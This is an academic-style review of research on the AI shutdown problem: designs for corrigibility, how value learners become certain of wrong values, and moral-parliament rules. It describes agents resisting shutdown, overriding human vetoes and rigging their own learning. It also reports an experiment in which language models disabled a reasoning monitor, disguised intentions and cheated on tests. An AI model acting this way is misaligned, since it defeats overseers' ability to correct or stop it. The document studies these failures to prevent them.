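In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that capable agents would resist shutdown in the cases that matter most. Several theorems suggest that an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its off switch if it expects to achieve more by continuing to run. Thorstad objects that these theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer to keep something in its mouth but still drop it when told to. A request to shut down can change what an AI believes about the consequences of continuing, and an AI that cares about people's wishes will also count disobedience as a bad outcome.

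Suppose the AI thinks that continuing to run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000 and is otherwise worth 90. The expected value of continuing is about 79, which is better than the 60 from shutting down. If its programmers' alarm raises its estimate of the chance to 5%, the expected value falls to about 36 and it should shut down. It should do so whenever the estimate is above about 2.8%. Thorstad argues that an AI would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning only if it were badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned about it, and that anyone who predicts resistance must defend one of those assumptions. Yudkowsky's claim about where learning ends is an assumption of this kind. Thorstad's point also applies best to an AI that still learns from warnings. An AI that thinks it already understands why people are afraid will hardly change its estimate.

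An AI that is certain of its goal can still benefit from oversight if it makes mistakes in pursuing that goal. *The Veto Variable* therefore counts an agent as "settled" only if it also expects people to correct none of its errors. Suppose 90% of an AI's plans are sound and worth 10 points each, and the rest are faulty and worth −50. Overseers stop half of the faulty plans and 5% of the sound ones. The AI then averages 4 points per plan alone and about 6 with oversight. If it comes to believe that only 1% of its plans are faulty, it expects 9.4 alone and about 9.2 with oversight, so it prefers to act alone. This reason for deference therefore also weakens as the AI becomes more confident in its own competence.

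### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, is one of the designs in which an AI's deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about its values. The designer adds a correction to the AI's score so that it expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. If it expects 90 from running and 60 from shutting down, the correction for a button press is 30. Becoming more certain of its values then gives the AI no reason to resist shutdown, because the correction grows with the loss it expects from shutting down.

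This works only if the correction stays exact. If the AI later expects 95 points from running and the correction is still 30, it will give up as many as 5 points to block the button. If it expects 85, it will give up as many as 5 points to get someone to press it. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes a related weakness in designs that cancel out the effect of a change of goal. These designs need a description of the world that leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signal, but a capable AI will know about both.

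Perfect indifference also has a drawback, because an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to repair it or to tell people what they need to know to use it well. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* similarly argues that utility indifference removes some incentives to resist shutdown but doesn't ensure that the AI is honest or that any agents it creates will accept shutdown.

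### Incomplete preferences

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes agents that have no preference at all between some outcomes. Such a gap in preferences differs from indifference because it can persist when one option becomes slightly better. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if you add a penny to it, but someone torn between careers in law and music won't usually choose law because the firm offers another pound a year. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* defines a gap in terms of trades: the agent won't give up either option to get the other.

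*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) applies this to how long an agent runs. It proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. Suppose disabling its off switch would leave the agent 5 points worse off at any given length. The only benefit would be a better chance of a longer run, which the agent ignores, so it leaves the switch alone. This holds however sure it is about what is valuable.

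The main assumption is that training can produce these gaps in preference and that they will last. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will choose plans worse than others available to them. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending with A, which it likes less than the A+ it started with. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes this and offers theorems on how such agents can avoid exploitation. In this example, the agent could refuse A because it has already given up A+, but designers would then have to make sure it learns this rule as well as the gaps.

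*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen et al., 2026) tests the idea on reinforcement-learning agents and language models. As Thorstad describes the reinforcement-learning work, the agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to choose almost evenly between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each. Thorstad objects that this measure of success leaves out the coins agents forgo by not always choosing the better length. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields two, an ordinary agent always chooses the long game, while a neutral agent, which chooses each length half the time, averages 1.5 coins. If the long game yields 100 coins, the neutral agent averages only 50.5.

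The objection is fair, but the loss comes from the same trait that keeps the agent from resisting shutdown. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would be to resist without that trait, and Thorstad thinks the case that resistance is likely is still weak. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises a different worry. Because the agent ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time, it may plan as though a tiny chance of running on after a shutdown command were a certainty.

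### Ranked safety values

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives, from highest to lowest: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Each is weighted heavily enough that the objectives below can't outweigh it. Suppose the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10 and the weights, in the same order, are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. If the AI acts without waiting for permission, its deference score drops from +1 to −1 and it loses 86 points. The most it could gain on truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined is 85, so it waits, however sure it is about the task.

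The calculation depends on a limit to how much the task can be worth. If the task could be worth 100, these weights would no longer be enough. Benavoli and colleagues need no such limit because they give a shutdown instruction absolute priority. They also require that the AI's preferences about the task stay the same whether or not it has received the instruction.

Nayebi's result that people will benefit also assumes that the overseer will switch the AI off whenever the evidence suggests it would do more harm than good. Nayebi proves that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee this benefit. An AI that always waits for the overseer's decision will do so even when the overseer is careless, or is the toddler in the self-driving car.

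The proof for AI systems that act over many steps holds only if the safety margins are larger than a quantity that rises with how much the AI cares about the future. With the weights in the order Nayebi specifies, this is possible only if the AI values each step less than a ninth as much as the one before. The upper bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with every extra step. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a far-sighted AI, the kind that would avoid shutdown in order to learn. The single-step guarantee is stronger, but it depends on the AI having learned what counts as deference, honesty and reversibility, and an AI that has learned the wrong idea of deference will give that wrong idea top priority.

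### The corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* starts with a robot that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the requests. By default, the robot goes straight to its target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusals, it first detours to press the button. If the designer rewards it for accepting requests, it stays near the tile to get more of them.

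Hudson's solution has two steps. The designer first lets the robot refuse requests at no cost, so it has nothing to gain from a detour. The designer then changes the reward for each act to

(value of the act under the original goal if the robot refused all requests) + (a small bonus if it accepts them).

Suppose the direct route is worth 90 if the robot refuses requests and the detour is worth 85. With a bonus of 1 for accepting, the direct route earns 90 with refusal and 91 with acceptance, and the detour earns 85 or 86. The robot does best by going straight to the target and accepting any request on the way. It receives this reward as soon as it chooses and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to protect its goal. It still behaves sensibly over time because the value of each act includes the long-run consequences. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal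 that assigns no value to its own survival, and that it doesn't reduce performance if nobody sends a request.

The robot must actually be as short-sighted as the design requires, and it needs good estimates of what would happen if it refused. Interfering with the official channel for requests must also leave the robot at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it has no reason to avoid interfering.

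Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using only instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor that would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal of passing the tests and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%, but they still cheated in 92% of cases. The transformation makes an AI accept correction without improving its current goal, so people have to notice the problem and step in before the damage is done. It also makes the AI accept new goals from whoever controls the official channel, including people who would use the AI for their own ends.

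## How a learner becomes certain, and certain of the wrong thing

A system's doubt about values generally doesn't last, which is one reason designers need ranked goals and altered rewards. When a learner compares hypotheses that predict different evidence, and the evidence keeps coming, it usually ends up putting most of its credence on one of them, even if none of them is true.

### When the truth is on the list

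*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) sets out the classic results, many of which David Freedman proved in 1963. One applies to a process with a finite number of outcomes, such as a coin or a die, whose chances stay the same from one trial to the next. If the learner's prior gives some credence to every region around the true chances, however small, its posterior will almost surely concentrate around the truth. A fair coin could land heads a third of the time forever and mislead the learner, but such runs have probability zero.

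Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. If one hypothesis is true and the other makes different predictions, the logarithm of the odds shifts towards the true one on average. These shifts add up, so a low prior on the true hypothesis delays the learner's confidence in it but doesn't prevent it.

Freedman showed that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, a learner can give credence to every region around the truth and still become certain of something else. Priors that avoid this exist, but a designer has to choose one deliberately. Human values are surely more complex than the rolls of a die, so giving the truth some credence may not be enough to learn them either.

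### When the truth is missing

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when all of a learner's hypotheses are false, its credence still concentrates on whichever one is closest to the truth.

Suppose the system in the valley watches whether residents walk to town through the marsh or along the farm road. They mildly prefer the marsh and choose it 60% of the time. But the system assumes that they either don't care and choose it 50% of the time, or love it and choose it 80% of the time.

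Each marsh walk favours 80% over 50% by 1.6 to 1, and each road walk favours 50% over 80% by 2.5 to 1. The natural logarithms of these ratios measure the evidence in units called nats, which add up from one observation to the next. The average evidence per walk for 50% over 80% is

0.4 ln 2.5 − 0.6 ln 1.6 ≈ 0.085 nats.

After 100 walks this comes to about 8.45 nats, or odds near 4,700 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis.

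| Walks observed | Typical odds of 50% over 80% | Typical odds of 60% over 50%, had 60% been on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50 | 68 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 100 | 4,700 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 500 | 2 × 10¹⁸ to 1 | 24,000 to 1 |

The system grows more confident as it gets more data and as one hypothesis fits that data better than the other, even if both are false. Suppose draining the marsh is right if residents don't care about it and wrong if they love it, with the same scores as before. Starting from even odds, the system stops considering the compromise of half-draining the marsh after about 26 walks and stops asking after about 43. After 100 walks, if a good act would gain as much as a bad one would lose, it will wait only for a person who makes fewer than one mistake in 4,700 decisions.

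A prior of one in a million on 60% would have been enough to prevent this in the long run, because 60% would have become as probable as 50% after about 690 walks. A prior of zero stays at zero after any number of walks.

Stuart Russell argued against Yudkowsky that a prior may leave out people's true utility function and still include one that is nearly as good. That may be so, but the learner won't necessarily find it, because the hypothesis that predicts best may not be the best goal. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that, for a very general class of models, credence concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average number of nats per observation by which a hypothesis predicts worse than the truth does. In the marsh example, the 50% hypothesis loses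 0.020 nats per walk and the 80% hypothesis loses 0.105, so credence concentrates on 50%. Yet residents who mildly prefer the marsh would be better off with a system that was certain they loved it, since it would leave the marsh alone.

A small difference in how often residents choose the marsh can also change the outcome. If they chose it 67% of the time, the system would become certain of the 80% hypothesis instead. At about 66.1%, the two hypotheses tie, and the system's credence would keep swinging between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other. Berk gives an example of such a tie in which the posterior never settles.

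### Slower learning and tests of the model

Overstating the noise in a robot's observations, as in the off-switch game, delays certainty but does not prevent it. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about an updating rule that raises each likelihood to a power below 1.

They get a different result from a rule that averages the learner's old credences with the Bayesian posterior and gives the posterior less and less weight as data accumulate. This learner settles on the best-fitting mixture of its hypotheses. In the marsh example, it gives a credence of two thirds to 50% and one third to 80%, so it predicts that marsh walks happen exactly 60% of the time. It stays unsure indefinitely, so it has a lasting reason to compromise. It may also have a reason to defer, because a robot that lets a person decide can benefit from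 her knowledge without changing its own mind. Asking her questions would eventually lose its value, though, because no single answer would change the robot's credences much.

The rule can also keep a learner from becoming certain of the right state. In one of Bervoets and colleagues' examples, a Bayesian who reads a signal backwards becomes certain of the wrong state, while a slow learner who makes the same mistake keeps a credence of 7/24 in the right one. But if both read the signal in the right direction and only overestimate its strength, the Bayesian becomes certain of the right state, while the slow learner's credence in it stops at 17/24.

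Another remedy is to test the model against the data. If the chance of a marsh walk were 50%, 600 or more in 1,000 walks would occur less than once in a billion attempts, so a system certain of 50% should doubt its list of hypotheses when it sees that many. Ordinary updating doesn't include this test, because it compares the hypotheses only with each other.

Carey shows how such a test can fail. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a robot that obeys every order for a set period and then checks how well its model predicted those orders. If the model predicted them badly, the robot obeys from then on. Carey imagines a robot that represents a good act and a bad act as the same act. It predicts perfectly that the person will order "the act", passes the check, and then performs the bad version every time. If the good version was shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order after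 the check.

### Doubt about the wrong thing

A robot can also have the right amount of doubt about one question and still ignore people because of an error elsewhere. In Carey's games, a robot can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky act worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. The robot's reward function is correct nine times in ten. Otherwise it contains a sign error, and the −50 becomes +54.

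The faulty robot is rightly unsure which case it is in, but it rates the risky act above the safe one in both (2 or 54, depending on the case, against 1 for the safe act), so no instruction can change its choice. In 5% of games this choice loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game can earn more than 2, no human policy has a positive expected value. Even with ideal instructions, the average is about −1.

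Giving the robot the option to shut down doesn't help if the robot decides whether to use it. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown command, the human can order the safe act and then shut down any robot that took the risky route. A sound robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9, provided neither can avoid the command.

The negative total depends on Carey's numbers. If the loss were 20 instead of 50, the total would be about 0.45 points even without the hard-coded command, so the game would be worth playing. The faulty robot would ignore the human in either case, even if it had more evidence about the question it is unsure of. Carey therefore wants a shutdown module that is small enough to verify and would work even if the prior and the reward function were wrong.

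### Evidence counted twice

A learner with a good list can still go wrong if it counts the same evidence repeatedly. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models an AI that learns from people who are also learning from it. Each person combines private observations with the AI's broadcast opinion, and the AI then treats that person's view as independent evidence.

Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's view, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A round trip from the AI to the people and back multiplies the confidence behind an opinion by

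(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is above 1, the group almost surely settles on a false value and grows more and more confident in it, even though everyone keeps receiving honest data. With 100 people, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. In the simulations, the group moved towards the truth when the product was 0.9 and reached a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. The drops are consistent with a loop but don't show that anyone came to believe something false. Still, in the loop that Qiu and colleagues model, an AI could go on asking people and obeying them, but this would do little to correct it because their answers would mostly repeat its own opinions.

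### An agent that must expect to succeed

Arbital's AI avoids shutdown because it expects to find the right values. Belot argues that on many problems, a Bayesian agent must expect to find the right answer.

Suppose a learner sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string is periodic. Any finite stretch is compatible with either answer. Belot proves that every prior fails to lead the learner to the truth on infinitely many strings, and that a prior under which further digits could always reverse the judgment fails on "typical" strings, in a precise topological sense. Yet every prior assigns probability zero to the set of strings on which it fails. A Bayesian therefore can't consistently choose a method for this problem and also think it has some chance of never reaching the truth.

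Philosophers dispute how much this matters. In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that the argument doesn't apply to Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases must add up to the probability of the whole. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that the worry mostly disappears for learners with a large but finite number of observations. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems on which success is typical, and complex ones on which it isn't.

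The point about finite data is a good one, because an AI has to act after a finite number of observations and can allow for the chance that it is wrong at that point. But it calculates that chance using only the hypotheses on its own list. Before the marsh system observes any walks, it puts the chance that 100 walks will leave it favouring a false hypothesis at less than one in a thousand. The real chance is 100%, because both of its hypotheses are false. The system therefore calculates that an off switch meant for the case where both are false has no value.

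### Preferences that behaviour can't reveal

Some doubts remain no matter how much evidence a learner sees. Belot gives the example of someone who hears the results of coin tosses and has to work out both the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but never the denomination.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that human preferences have this problem in an extreme form. What a person does depends on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. If the learner knows nothing about how well she pursues it, any behaviour is compatible with any preferences. The same behaviour could come from a perfectly rational person acting on her preferences, a perfectly irrational person acting against them, or a person with no preferences at all.

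Favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. These absurd readings are about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be, and simpler than a realistic account of her wants and biases. Reversing both the wants and the biases in the realistic account gives another that is about equally simple. This part of the argument is not fully formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add assumptions about what people want or how they err, because observation alone can't supply them.

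Permanent doubt of this sort doesn't preserve deference. Suppose a system can predict everything a person will do. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to the ordinary reading, that she chooses well, and 0.6 to the reversed one. She would veto a plan worth −10 on the ordinary reading and +10 on the reversed one. The plan has an expected value of +2 and accepting her veto is worth 0, so the system overrides her. Her objection is no evidence against the plan, because the system expected it on either reading. The system can't compromise either, since whatever is good on one reading is equally bad on the other. A system can keep compromising only while the remaining readings share an acceptable option.

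A designer could restore deference by making the learner assume that people usually choose what is good for them. But that assumption also makes people's behaviour evidence of their values, so the learner can become certain again.

Less extreme ambiguity is common. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies how machines infer goals from behaviour, removing all ambiguity and modelling error will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that a learner can end up severely misaligned if it even slightly confuses what people value for its own sake with what they value as a means. If people can't rank some options, as Benavoli and colleagues argue, a learner that considers only complete rankings has ruled out their true preferences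 from the start.

### Values that change

Current methods of fine-tuning language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and fixed, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). The marsh system does the same. If two thirds of the walks came from people who choose the marsh half the time, and the rest from people who choose it 80% of the time, the overall rate would be 60%, but the system would still become certain that everyone was indifferent.

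A system that allows for changes in the residents' views has a better reason to stay cautious, because its old evidence goes out of date. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the residents switch from one view to the other, and the system faces a new decision with the valley's scores every year. A year after getting a definite answer, it is 98% sure and acts without asking. After two years its credence has dropped to about 96%, below the 97.5% threshold for acting without asking, so it asks again. It also has a recurring reason to let residents overrule it, since they will know about a change before it does.

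This reason disappears if the system can change the residents' views itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. His ratings total 800 over ten rounds. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him, and afterwards he does not want to stop it.

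Holding the system to Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it could lock in preferences that a person would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot learns from the user and keeps encouraging those patterns. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so risk-averse that it would have the AI do nothing in many settings. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

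### Moral questions that no observation settles

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, notes that an agent can remain morally uncertain even after collecting all the morally relevant information. For example, no survey of marsh birds will establish whether they matter for their own sake. An agent that remains uncertain can go on compromising between different moral views.

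Whether the system defers depends on how much it trusts people's moral judgement. Suppose it is evenly split about the valley and believes the council is right 95% of the time. Obeying the council scores 8 and draining half scores 6, so it obeys. If the council says "A", the system becomes 95% sure of A. If the council later changes its mind, and the system counts that as new and equally reliable evidence, it becomes evenly split again and drains half the valley instead of obeying.

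A system can also become certain about a moral question without observing anything that bears on it, because its designer has to decide what counts as evidence. Suppose it treats each resident's opinion as independent and right 51% of the time. If 600 of 1,000 residents favour farmland, the system will calculate odds of about 3,000 to 1 that farmland is the right choice. This certainty comes almost entirely from the assumption of independence, which would be badly wrong if most of the residents had read the same newspaper.

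### Steering what it learns

An agent that can influence what it is taught may prefer to learn some values rather than others. Armstrong gives the example of an agent evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which it should value. If it acts without asking, it causes three deaths, for an expected score of 1.5. Asking should be worth 2, the average of 1 for the cake and 3 for the deaths. But an agent that judges its future acts by its present, divided values counts the cake as 0.5 and the deaths as 1.5, so asking appears to be worth only their average, 1, and the agent acts without asking.

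Correcting that mistake isn't enough. Suppose the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake", but its values stay evenly split until it hears the answer. Asking would then lead to one cake and a score of 1, while staying ignorant would still be worth 1.5. If cakes were the easier option, asking would score higher. Armstrong lists ways a capable agent could get the higher-scoring answer, such as asking leading questions or approaching people when they are tired. In the valley, the system could survey farmers and skip the birdwatchers, so the answers would no longer restrain it.

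Armstrong's remedy, "conservation of expected ethics", requires that no act change the agent's expected future credence in any set of values. This must hold given any fact the agent might learn, so an agent that can predict the answer "cake" must already favour cake. Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent and thinks the condition may be too strict to be useful.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, develop the problem with the example of a child who will take up whichever career a parent names, and who can choose which parent to ask. The mother will say "banker", which earns 10 points, and the father will say "doctor", which earns 1. Even if asking the mother loses 5 points whatever the career, the child asks her and ends up with 5 points instead of 1, although asking the father would score higher under either set of values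 taken alone. They call such a learning process "riggable".

Keeping the average credence fixed doesn't rule out all manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent wants that side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want the other side to win. This switch leaves its expected credences at one half, but the agent still makes it because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

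Armstrong and colleagues propose solving this with an "uninfluenceable" learning process, in which the right values depend only on facts about the world that the agent can't alter, and they offer a method for converting any learning process into one. Such an agent learns about values from evidence and can't steer the result, but it can still become confident in one answer, and it can still be wrong if the right answer was never among those it considered.

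## Moral parliaments when one theory gains most of the seats

An agent that can't steer its own learning may still become confident in one moral view. How much it then concedes to the views it now doubts depends on the rule it uses to combine them. Some rules model moral views as parties to a negotiation, each with seats or money in proportion to the agent's credence in it. These rules encourage compromise, but a view's bargaining power shrinks as the agent loses confidence in it.

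### The main rules

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare several rules using the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has credence 0.4 in a view that counts only human welfare, 0.3 in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 0.1 in one that counts all animals, and 0.2 in an absolute ban on eating pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry.

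If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted averaging that the system in the valley uses, she probably orders the curry, because she gives up only a little pleasure and the other dishes are seriously wrong on some of her views.

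Another problem with following the most likely theory is that the result depends on how the agent counts theories. Someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism and 10% sure of egoism would act as a utilitarian. But if she divides utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions, each has a credence of only 9%, and she must act as an egoist.

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, described a parliament that he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide. In an ordinary majority vote, delegates with 51% of the seats would never have to compromise. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with every option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.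 Delegates with 90% of the seats then have a reason to make concessions, because they believe they could face a 10% chance of losing. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of her income to research on threats to human survival.

Newberry and Ord develop this into "proportional chances voting". In their version, delegates can propose new options and trade votes on one question for votes on another. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

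Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and keep the negotiation. With two theories, their agent picks the option that maximises

p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the credences, u₁ and u₂ are the option's scores under the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the scores if the negotiation fails. The logarithm falls without limit as a theory's gain approaches zero, so if the agent can choose lotteries between options, this rule always gives some gain to a theory with nonzero credence.

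Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make deals. In the paper's main example, Jane has 60% credence that deworming children does five times as much good per dollar as funding soup kitchens, and 40% credence in the reverse. Her representatives have nothing to trade, so she gives 60% of her fortune to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. If she maximized expected choiceworthiness instead, she would give everything to deworming, because each dollar she moved there from soup kitchens would raise the expected choiceworthiness.

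The representatives can make a deal when their choices would otherwise cancel out. In another case, Jane is evenly split between a view on which creating happy people is very good and one on which it is very bad. Without a deal, half her money would go to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, with no overall effect. Both representatives do better by putting everything into malaria nets, which score 3 on each view, compared with 10 for the best charity on that view. If Jane's credence in the first view rises to 90%, the same bargaining method puts 78% of her money into the fertility charity and 22% into nets. At 99%, about 2% goes to nets.

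### What a minority view keeps

In the valley, the minority view is B, on which the marsh matters more. The table shows how much of the marsh survives under each rule as the system's credence in B falls. The last row covers a case in which the city also gives the system a budget to divide between farms and marsh.

| Rule | Credence 0.5 | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.1 | Credence 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
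| Likeliest theory | Tie | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Expected choiceworthiness, loss of 30 | Half the valley | Half the valley | Tie between half and nothing | Nothing |
| Expected choiceworthiness, loss of 300 | Half the valley | Half the valley | Half the valley | Nothing |
| Parliament whose delegates expect a lottery | Half the valley | Half the valley | Tie between half and nothing | Nothing |
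| Bargaining weighted by credence | Half the valley | Half the valley | Half the valley | 10% chance of half |
| Real lottery, no deals | 50% chance of the whole valley | 30% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
| Budget split by credence | 50% of the budget | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The likeliest-theory rule drops B below one half, whereas the threshold under expected choiceworthiness depends on the stakes. If draining the marsh would lose L points under B, the system stops compromising when its credence in B falls below

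4 / (L + 10).

This gives 0.1 for a loss of 30 and about 0.013 for a loss of 300.

In the parliament, A's delegates compare the compromise, worth 6 to them, with the lottery they think they face. If B has a share q of the seats, the lottery is worth 10 − 40q to A, so A's delegates accept the compromise until q falls to 0.1. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same threshold when B would lose 30 if the marsh were drained, but only because A would also lose 30 if the fields were flooded. A's delegates consider only A's loss, so raising B's to 300 would not lower the value of q at which they abandon the compromise.

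A small minority can still get part of what it wants if the delegates may propose new options. Suppose smaller reserves score in proportion to their size, so that leaving 2.5% of the valley as marsh scores 9.8 under A and −28.2 under B. If B holds one seat in 100, the lottery has an expected score of 9.6 under A and −29.6 under B, so the delegates on both sides prefer the small reserve.

This deal depends on deceiving the delegates. If A's delegates knew that the option with the most votes always wins, they could drain the whole valley without making any offer. Newberry and Ord point out that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know. A designer who used AI models as delegates would have to hide the real rule from them.

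In the bargaining row, each view gets its worst available score if talks fail. The system is certain to half-drain the valley if its credence in B is at least 0.1. Below that, the probability of half-draining is ten times the credence. A loss of 300 would give the same result, because this method doesn't compare the size of one theory's losses with another's. Kaczmarek and colleagues show that multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten leaves the bargain unchanged.

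In one case the three philosophers discuss, an agent is 90% sure that it would be wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers and 10% sure that it would be right. Under a lottery, there is a 10% chance that the agent pushes him. Their alternative is for the agent to do whatever the lottery is most likely to select, which gives the minority view no influence here. One of the three finds the lottery plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a related worry about their own method, which treats splitting a charity budget 60 to 40 as exactly as good as tossing a coin weighted 60 to 40 to decide where all of it goes. They tentatively conclude that their method is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

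Newberry and Ord argue that parliaments lead to compromises that an agent maximizing expected choiceworthiness would miss. Suppose each of two views has a favorite option that scores 10 on that view and 0 on the other, and a compromise scores 4 on both. At equal credences, the agent would reject the compromise because either favorite averages 5. Delegates who care about expected scores would also reject it, because each side expects 5 from the lottery. If the compromise scores 6, both methods choose it when the credences lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The parliament's advantage must therefore come from deals across several questions, or from delegates who dislike risk.

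### Fanaticism

Expected choiceworthiness can keep an agent cautious at very high confidence if the stakes are large enough. But it can also let a theory the agent considers almost certainly false determine what it does, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is about to pay for malaria nets when she hears of a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. She has almost no faith in the religion, but the claimed stakes are so large that, under expected choiceworthiness, she must give to the second charity.

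With a credence of one in a million in B, the valley system would still leave half the marsh alone if the loss from draining the marsh were above about 4 million points under B. If half-draining were just as bad under B, a loss above about 40 million points would make the system flood every field, despite its 99.9999% credence that farmland matters more.

A designer could limit how large a loss any theory may claim. But under the formula above, any limit on L also sets a credence below which B has no influence. With a limit of 390, B loses its influence once the system is 99% sure of A. An agent using this rule therefore can't both stay cautious at every level of confidence and avoid fanaticism.

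Parliaments and bargaining avoid the problem by giving each theory influence according to its credence, however high the stakes are under that theory. Newberry and Ord admit that when three theories each have a third of the seats, a parliament may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. They cite a result by Nick Beckstead on ordinary uncertainty, which suggests that any rule must either have a fault of this kind, be reckless about tiny chances of huge stakes, or be too timid about them.

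### The agenda and the fallback

A minority theory's influence also depends on which decisions the parliament considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on preventing human extinction or on helping homeless people. One of her theories cares mostly about extinction and slightly favours killing the one person. The other cares mostly about not killing and slightly favours helping homeless people.

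| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction prevention | 10 and −10 | 9 and 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9 and −9 | −10 and 10 |

If Jenny bargains over both decisions at once, each theory determines the decision that matters more under that theory. With the scores in the table, this holds until her credence in either theory falls to 5%. If she bargains over the decisions separately, each theory's chance of determining either decision equals her credence in that theory. So if she has 10% credence in a theory that opposes killing, combining the decisions guarantees that the killing is prevented, while separating them gives only a 10% chance of preventing it.

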